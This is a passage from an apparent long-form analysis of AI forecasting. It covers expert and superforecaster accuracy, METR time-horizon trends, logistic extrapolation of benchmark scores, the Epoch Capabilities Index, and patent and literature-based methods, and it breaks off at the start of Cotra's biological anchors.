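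In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The AI results therefore don't prove that AI experts understand AI, since people who always expect rapid progress in their own field will look well informed whenever it speeds up. There is no standard correction for this bias, because experts forecasting wind and solar power mostly expected costs to fall more slowly than they did.

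Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that require no subject knowledge, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

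Tetlock's political experts lost to similar rules decades earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that AI forecasters should simply extrapolate. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and rules like these are hard to beat on such questions.

A forecaster using the no-change rule in 2022 would have predicted that AI would never win an Olympiad gold medal and that its benchmark scores would stay where they were, so the rule must have failed badly on the four outcomes in the table. The trend rule's performance on them is less clear, because the Institute's summary reports it only for all 38 questions together, and a medal is a yes-or-no event with no series of past values to extend. The tournament shows that "no change" is a poor guide to AI, but not whether a trend line would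 have beaten the experts.

The organizers had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. They compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, from AI and other causes. All the correlations were close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the rest.

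This is a weaker result than it looks. With 38 questions, luck accounts for a good deal of anyone's score, and a noisy measure of skill will correlate poorly with everything, even if skilled forecasters do hold distinctive views. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. (Some analysts have already compared the tournament's forecasts of AI spending with the inputs to a timeline model, though few AI specialists answered those questions, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.)

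### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks a new set of questions roughly every month and will continue through 2028, so it can show whether people learn from their mistakes, which a tournament held once can't. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Fewer than half of the experts build or study AI systems for a living. Seventy-six are computer scientists, 41 of them professors, and another 76 work in the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The largest group, 119 people, works on AI policy, and 68 experts are economists.

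The experts' profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. In the first three rounds, the Institute compared the forecasts of each pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. Forecasts vary much more within each group than between groups. On whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less.

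The next table compares some of the panel's forecasts with events so far. Most of the outcomes come from Todd, a member of the panel.

| Measure | What panelists expected | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 23% of experts expected AI to master it by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
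| Longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI | About 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every outcome is higher or earlier than the forecast, or on course to be, but some of the misses are weaker evidence than others. A reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro then had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five of them, and a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62% could plausibly produce that result. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, presumably for a different model or set of problems.

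Some panelists did expect rapid progress. The median forecast was 33%, but a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% on the same coding problems by 2030.

Superforecasters also predicted when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasts with human ones. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. By July 2026, AI and superforecasters were probably level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. Several superforecasters had warned that this design could lead to AI beating the benchmark too early.

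### How far the panel has changed its mind

In the spring of 2026, the Institute repeated a question from the panel's first round. Panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

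The Forecasting Research Institute followed 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both rounds. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in the first round to "technology of the century" in 2026.

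Experts on the panel now give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, up from 32% nine months earlier. This is the closest the panel has come to forecasting transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, because agriculture and the industrial revolution both belong at level 9.

Three percentage points is a small change after so many surprises. Among the returning panelists, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The panelists may have been slow to learn, or they may have reasoned, sensibly, that a model can become very good at competition mathematics without changing the economy much.

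### A question about other people's answers

One of the panel's most widely quoted results was a mistake. The first report on the panel said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can unload the dishwasher in some homes.

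The Institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best description of events. Their answers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities that each scenario would happen. Someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that she'll win.

Suppose Elena thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway, since some people are easily impressed. Her expected share is:

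0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%

The panel scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 27%. A reader of the original report would have concluded that she thought rapid progress was almost three times as likely as she does.

Readers on an online forum spotted the problem in November 2025. By early December the Institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The underlying data are still flawed. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question and given his own probability of the scenario. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% mixes predictions of what panelists would choose with respondents' own probabilities.

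The Institute had a decent reason for asking this way, since anyone can count votes even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. The panel's question about AGI also relies on a vote, but it asks for the probability that most panelists will agree. That avoids this confusion, though each answer still mixes a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will vote.

Asking for both would have been better. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, used the same three scenarios but asked respondents directly how likely each one was. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. The panel's experts had expected 72% of panelists to choose one of those two scenarios. The difference can't be attributed to the wording, because the respondents and the date also differed.

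Some critics also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI handles half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. One critic considered this extremely unlikely by 2030, but a few panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario in 2025.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd found in his October 2026 comparison that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

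He judged his own forecasts as strictly as anyone else's. For three of the five formal forecasts he reviews, the outcome fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. In the summer of 2025, he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. The score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

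Todd's ranking is plausible, but it rests on few questions, which he chose after he knew most of the outcomes, and a different selection could change it. The groups also answered different questions. Panelists gave numbers for particular benchmarks, while executives made loose public statements about machines smarter than any human, and Todd had to judge how far progress was behind those statements. He gives no overall score for any group.

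Another group forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI. About three-quarters of them said they had worked on or studied AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, they predicted 1.1 and the best score was 1.13.

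The newsletter's readers were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 13 too low on a test of everyday computer use. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. Their FrontierMath forecast still suggests that underestimating AI was avoidable. They predicted a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd, with over half a year more evidence, predicted for the end of 2026.

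### Whether forecasters expected the old trend to return

One of Todd's two explanations for his errors is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or fall back to the earlier pace. He often forecast something in between, and the faster pace continued.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, apparently because of models trained to reason at length. But in early 2025 the faster trend was only about a year old, so it was reasonable to forecast a rate between that trend and the slower one before it, even though those forecasts turned out badly.

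We can test whether other people did the same by looking at the panel's forecasts of time horizons. In April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is about 1.2 doublings (log₂(3.4/1.5)) in 255 days, or one every seven months, which is almost exactly METR's rate for 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, the horizon would have reached about 11 hours. (METR calculated both rates for 50% success, so the match is approximate.) Todd's own forecast was six hours, about halfway between 3.4 and 11 in doublings.

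The explanation fits the panel's forecasts for 2026 very well, but it was a worse excuse by then because the faster trend had lasted about two years.

It doesn't fit the panel's longer forecasts. Experts gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so if AI reaches the target around the middle of 2030, each doubling takes almost three years. No trend in METR's data is nearly that slow. The two medians may belong to different people, and tasks of eight hours *or more* are a harder target than an eight-hour horizon, but neither seems enough to explain so large a slowdown. The experts must have expected AI to hit some obstacle.

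A change of pace in 2024 cannot explain the mistakes in Steinhardt's contest, which ended in 2023. Its forecasters were already guessing too low before there was a faster trend for them to doubt.

### Reading benchmark scores on a straight line

Todd's other explanation is that he misread the scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a trivial gain of two percentage points, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

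Benchmark scores can't follow a straight line forever, because they stop at 100%. Many follow something closer to an S-shaped logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here p is the score as a fraction, t is time, a sets the starting point and b sets the speed. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems failed. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor in every period:

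p / (1 − p) = e^(a + bt)

Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25, and going from 10% to 12% by only 1.23. Todd's comparison is therefore about right for low scores. (It fails higher up, since nothing can double from 60%.)

Suppose a model scores 2% on a new benchmark, and six months later a better one scores 4%. To project later scores, one forecaster adds two percentage points every six months, while another multiplies the odds by 2.04.

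| Years after the first score | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 60% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |

The two forecasts are too close after one year to tell which forecaster was right, but after three years one forecast is badly wrong.

FrontierMath scores allow a rough test of straight-line and logistic extrapolation. The best score was 2% in late 2024, 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A straight line through the first two scores gives about 69% for September. On a logistic curve, the odds grew by a factor of 33 in the first year, and nine more months at the same rate gives 90%, which is much closer to the actual result.

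However, the difference between a linear and a logistic forecast depends on where the series starts. In December 2024, just after the forecasting survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Starting from 24%, the straight line gives 52% for September 2026 and the logistic curve gives 54%, both far too low. Linear extrapolation causes large errors when scores are close to zero, but it makes little difference in the middle of the range, where the logistic curve is nearly straight.

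Curves can also lead people to expect too much. Some of the newsletter's readers argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had reached the steep part of the S-curve and would soon approach the maximum. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The logistic formula sets the ceiling at 100%, but some benchmarks contain faulty problems that no model can solve. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

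It's hard to say how many other forecasters made Todd's mistake. The panel's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030, rises by less than five points a year, which looks like straight-line extrapolation. But someone who thought hard programming problems would remain beyond AI for years could have given the same numbers. The reasons people wrote down are better evidence. On Cybench, where the newsletter's readers were furthest off, some didn't extrapolate and only remarked that the test was hard. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that excels at hacking invites scrutiny.

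### Where experts and superforecasters still disagree

Experts forecast progress on AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters in 2022 and 2023, but the two groups' forecasts have since mostly converged. In late 2025, they gave similar forecasts on most of the panel's questions, and when they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than experts. Their median date for success on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years before the experts', and their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts'.

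Superforecasters had more to correct, so it's unsurprising that they revised their forecasts further. The larger revision also fits their reputation for updating on new evidence. An analyst who gives less weight to superforecasters' AI forecasts because of the 2022 tournament may be correcting for a bias the group no longer has.

In a small pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, along with ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave it 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, so a single test result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups.

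No such result settled their disagreement about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts gave every one of these events a median probability above 18%, and the superforecasters put them all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close. Most of the experts took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this, and they doubted that AGI would have such extreme effects anyway, because of physical limits and human intervention. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude, but the gap between the groups is so wide that it is probably not due to chance.

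Karger and colleagues found a similar division in a larger sample. Their respondents disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they differed on how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they differed on how fast AI would improve. Even if the rapid scenario came true, the economists expected growth of about 3.5% a year. Forecasters who define transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration of growth expect closer to 20% or 30%. Neither benchmark scores nor any of the panel's questions resolved so far can show which group is right.

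## Extrapolating AI trends and mining publications and patents

Simple extrapolation beat experts at forecasting the cost of several energy technologies. Unlike cost, AI ability has no natural unit, so forecasters have to construct one before they can extrapolate it. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them while being timed. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. METR recorded more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating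 the figure.

The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes eight hours.

AI models then attempt the same tasks about eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve:

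p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Its horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes, which implies a β of almost exactly 1. With that β, the formula predicts that the model would complete 92% of five-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

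A task's length is also only part of what makes it hard for AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues regress the logarithm of the horizon on each model's release date. If log h = a + b × date, the horizon doubles every (log 2)/b. For 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon without changing the slope much.

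A later reanalysis supports METR's doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would be faster than METR reports.

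METR's task lengths also depend on how well the people being timed know the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested five problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour task on METR's scale therefore takes a capable newcomer an hour, but might take someone who knows the code 3 to 12 minutes.

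### Seven months or 3.6 months

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the 2025 paper. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Over the next 20 months, it would have grown to about 7 hours at the older rate and about 47 hours at the newer one. The models actually reached up to 27 hours.

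That result is closer to the faster rate but doesn't fit either one, probably in part because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A trend that doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 27 hours in November 2026 would have been at about 34 minutes in March 2025, instead of an hour.

An earlier revision shows how new tasks can change the slope of the trend. In January 2026, METR expanded its set to 228 tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of newer models rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring mostly the same models.

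The choice of starting year makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 wanted to predict the longest time horizon in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest horizon measured so far, at about 5.3 hours. METR's revised data gave three doubling times.

| First models included | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
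| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The reported 27 hours falls between the first two forecasts and far below the third, though the new tasks make this a rough comparison. Extrapolating only the latest, faster trend would have given a forecast more than three times the reported figure.

Kwa and colleagues had faced the same choice a year earlier. Models released in 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few of them for a reliable forecast. So METR wrote 66 very short tasks, which let it measure models as weak as GPT-2, and published the seven-month trend from the longer record. This was statistically sensible, but the doubling time METR now reports is closer to three months than to seven.

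Forecasters have to judge what caused the trend to decide which years to include in it, because the data can't determine the choice. If AI companies made a lasting change to how they train models in 2024, earlier models are a poor guide to later ones. But if that change produced a burst of easy gains, it is safer to extrapolate from the long record.

The shape of the curve is a smaller problem for now. According to METR, an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR can't usefully fit an S-shaped curve, because growth hasn't slowed and the ceiling could be almost anywhere.

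Even a range derived from the trend can be wrong. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that horizons would pass a month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach 167 hours around September 2027. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would get there by the middle of 2028, just before the range begins.

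### Whether progress sped up after 2024

A second series helps to check whether the acceleration is real or a product of METR's tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

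A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. It assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. The paper makes this simplification partly because nobody had tested more complex versions.

Epoch AI found that the best models improved on this index by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its data from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later one. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the index.

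The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, while other models have improved by 6 points a year.

METR's scale may exaggerate the 2024 acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between late 2023, when a version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025. Fithian's result can't explain the faster growth in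 Epoch's index, which doesn't use human times, or METR's growth beyond 30 minutes.

Epoch AI compared different curves for the acceleration and found that two separate straight lines, with a break between them, best predicted unseen data. A forecaster who accepts this result should expect steady progress at the new rate. A curve that kept bending upward would give much earlier dates.

The trend may have broken again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the assessment estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but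 had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this view, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic did later.

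If nostalgebraist is right, progress should continue at about its present pace, or slow down once the gains from reasoning training run out. If AI assistance caused the second acceleration, better models should speed up research further, and a linear extrapolation will underestimate progress. Both explanations fit the public scores. They disagree about what happened inside one company, so an insider's judgment is more informative here than another year of published scores.

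Other recent measurements disagree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's data on the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The capability indexes show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long answer, which a test of predicting the next piece of text can't detect.

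But recent index scores have been high. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before, so at 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168. The six-point difference is a modest surprise, and one model isn't enough to establish a new trend.

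The evidence that AI progress has been faster since 2024 is strong, because measures built in different ways show it. Whether progress sped up again in 2025 or 2026 is much less certain, and forecasts for the 2030s depend heavily on whether it did.

### When a test runs out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and these become scarce as models improve. When a model can complete nearly everything in a test, the test is saturated, and a much better model would get almost the same score.

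The January 2026 set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of them, and the other lengths were estimates. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

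Calibrating long tasks takes a lot of human time. Three people attempting a 100-hour task would need 300 hours of skilled work, more than a tenth of all the human time in the original study. As models improve, METR will probably have to rely more on estimated task lengths, which puts more expert judgment into the measurements as well as into the choice of trend.

According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Some also lose value because their questions leak into training data. Farmer and Lafond's error formula shows that a two-year series is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast. Combining benchmarks into an index gives a longer record, but the apparent pace of progress then depends partly on the method used to combine them.

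### Work that no program can score

METR's original tasks all have answers that a computer can check. AI companies can use the same kind of automatic checking to train their models, so progress should be fastest on tasks like these.

To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the study has no data on work that messy.

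However, AI improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. This is decent evidence that messiness delays AI but does not stop it, at least within the narrow range that METR tested.

METR's newer tests include work that people have to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rates the newest models' evaluation designs as "borderline above the bar", whereas models' designs were clearly below it a year ago. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish, and a grade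 like "borderline" gives forecasters little to extrapolate.

Real work inside AI companies may provide a better test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for tasks their employees gave to AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon for the same model is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon for the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

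The ratio of 133 is probably too high. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and in the original study, horizons at 80% were about a fifth as long. That would give a little over 5 hours, or about 27 times OpenAI's figure. Some employees may also have asked for things nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses.

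A 27-fold gap is still large, but its effect on a forecast depends on whether it stays constant. If it does, AI needs 4.8 extra doublings to do on real work what it does on benchmarks, a delay of about 17 months at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. If that continues, the benchmark trend will overstate progress on real work by more each year. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the gap is growing, but Naam's argument is the most serious challenge to extrapolating time horizons, and further releases of the same data could test it fairly soon.

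### From a longer horizon to a changed society

Even if the trend continues perfectly and applies to real work, a forecaster still has to decide what time horizon would be enough to transform society. One forecaster might choose a month of work and another might choose ten years, or about 20,000 hours, and no past case shows which is right. The second threshold is 120 times the first and takes 6.9 more doublings, which is two years at the current rate and four at the old one.

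METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so software could be largely automated while other work has barely changed. Time horizons measure only capability, so timeline models need further assumptions.

### Improvement rates estimated from patents

Most technologies have no equivalent of METR and no long record of their performance, but patents can serve as a substitute. In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee used patents to estimate a yearly rate of improvement for nearly every technology in the US patent system.

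Singh and colleagues first sorted 97% of patents into 1,757 technologies. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so they form a network. A patent is central if many chains of citations linking older inventions to newer ones pass through it. The researchers calculated the average centrality of each technology's patents and converted it into a rate of improvement. They reasoned that a technology improves faster if it can draw on, and feed into, advances in many other fields.

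The conversion from patent centrality to improvement rate is based on about 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had measured over time. Among these, centrality was good at separating fast improvement from slow, but it gives only a rough estimate for any particular technology. Nobody can check the estimates for most of the other 1,700 technologies because they lack performance data, which is why patents were used.

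The estimated improvement rates ranged from about 2% a year for mechanical skin treatments, such as hair removal, to more than 200% for a type of network software. Most of the fastest-improving technologies were software. A technology that improves by 2% a year takes 35 years to double its performance, while one that improves by 200% triples it every year. A difference that large could help an investor choose between fields even if each estimate were off by half.

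For transformative AI, the method supports a fairly weak conclusion, that software-based technologies tend to improve quickly. A forecaster who knew that some branch of AI was improving by 100% a year would still need to know how much improvement transformative AI requires. Patent data also arrive late, since offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, and by then a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months has grown 32-fold. Companies publish many important advances in AI as papers or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

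### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

Papers appear faster than patents, and computers can search them for signs of where a field is going. Mario Krenn and colleagues (2023) tried this on AI research in *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction*. They extracted about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers and built a network in which two concepts are linked if they appear together in a paper's title or abstract. The task is to use the network from one year to predict which unlinked pairs researchers will connect over the next few years.

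Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods. The best ones used features that people had chosen, such as how many neighbors two concepts already shared, rather than simply giving the whole concept network to a neural network. This resembles Dawes's division of labor, in which people choose the variables and a formula combines them.

The standard measure of accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random pair that later became linked above a random pair that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, perfect ranking scores 1, and the best methods scored above 0.9.

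That score is good but easy to misread. 64,000 concepts form about two billion possible pairs, and researchers will connect very few of them. Suppose one unlinked pair in a thousand becomes linked. A typical method with an AUC of 0.9 could identify 80% of those pairs while wrongly flagging about 17% of the rest. Only about one flagged pair in 200 would then actually become linked. A researcher looking for ideas can concentrate on the very top of the ranking, where the odds are better, but the ranking is of little help to a forecaster who wants to know whether one particular breakthrough will happen.

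A link also shows only that somebody wrote about two ideas together. Xuemei Gu and Krenn (2025) addressed part of this problem in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*. They used 21 million papers from across the sciences and added citation data to predict which new combinations would attract attention. The AUC was above 0.9 in most of their tests. But a much-cited combination may not work very well, and a technique can work well for years before many people cite it.

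These methods could warn forecasters that researchers are moving toward a topic, for instance by linking robot manipulation to a technique that has succeeded elsewhere. They would be most useful if transformative AI depends on new combinations of ideas already in the literature. They are poorly suited to forecasting progress that comes from scale. When OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, it mostly took the design of GPT-2 and made it more than a hundred times larger. The concepts involved were already linked, and a network of concepts does not record a model's size.

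## Timeline models built on expert estimates

The size of AI models was central to the best-known timeline model of the early 2020s. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built it in 2020 to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Her 169-page report is full of trend data, equations and graphs, but the numbers that determine the date are mostly judgments.

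### Biological anchors, step by step

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she based her estimate on six comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors".

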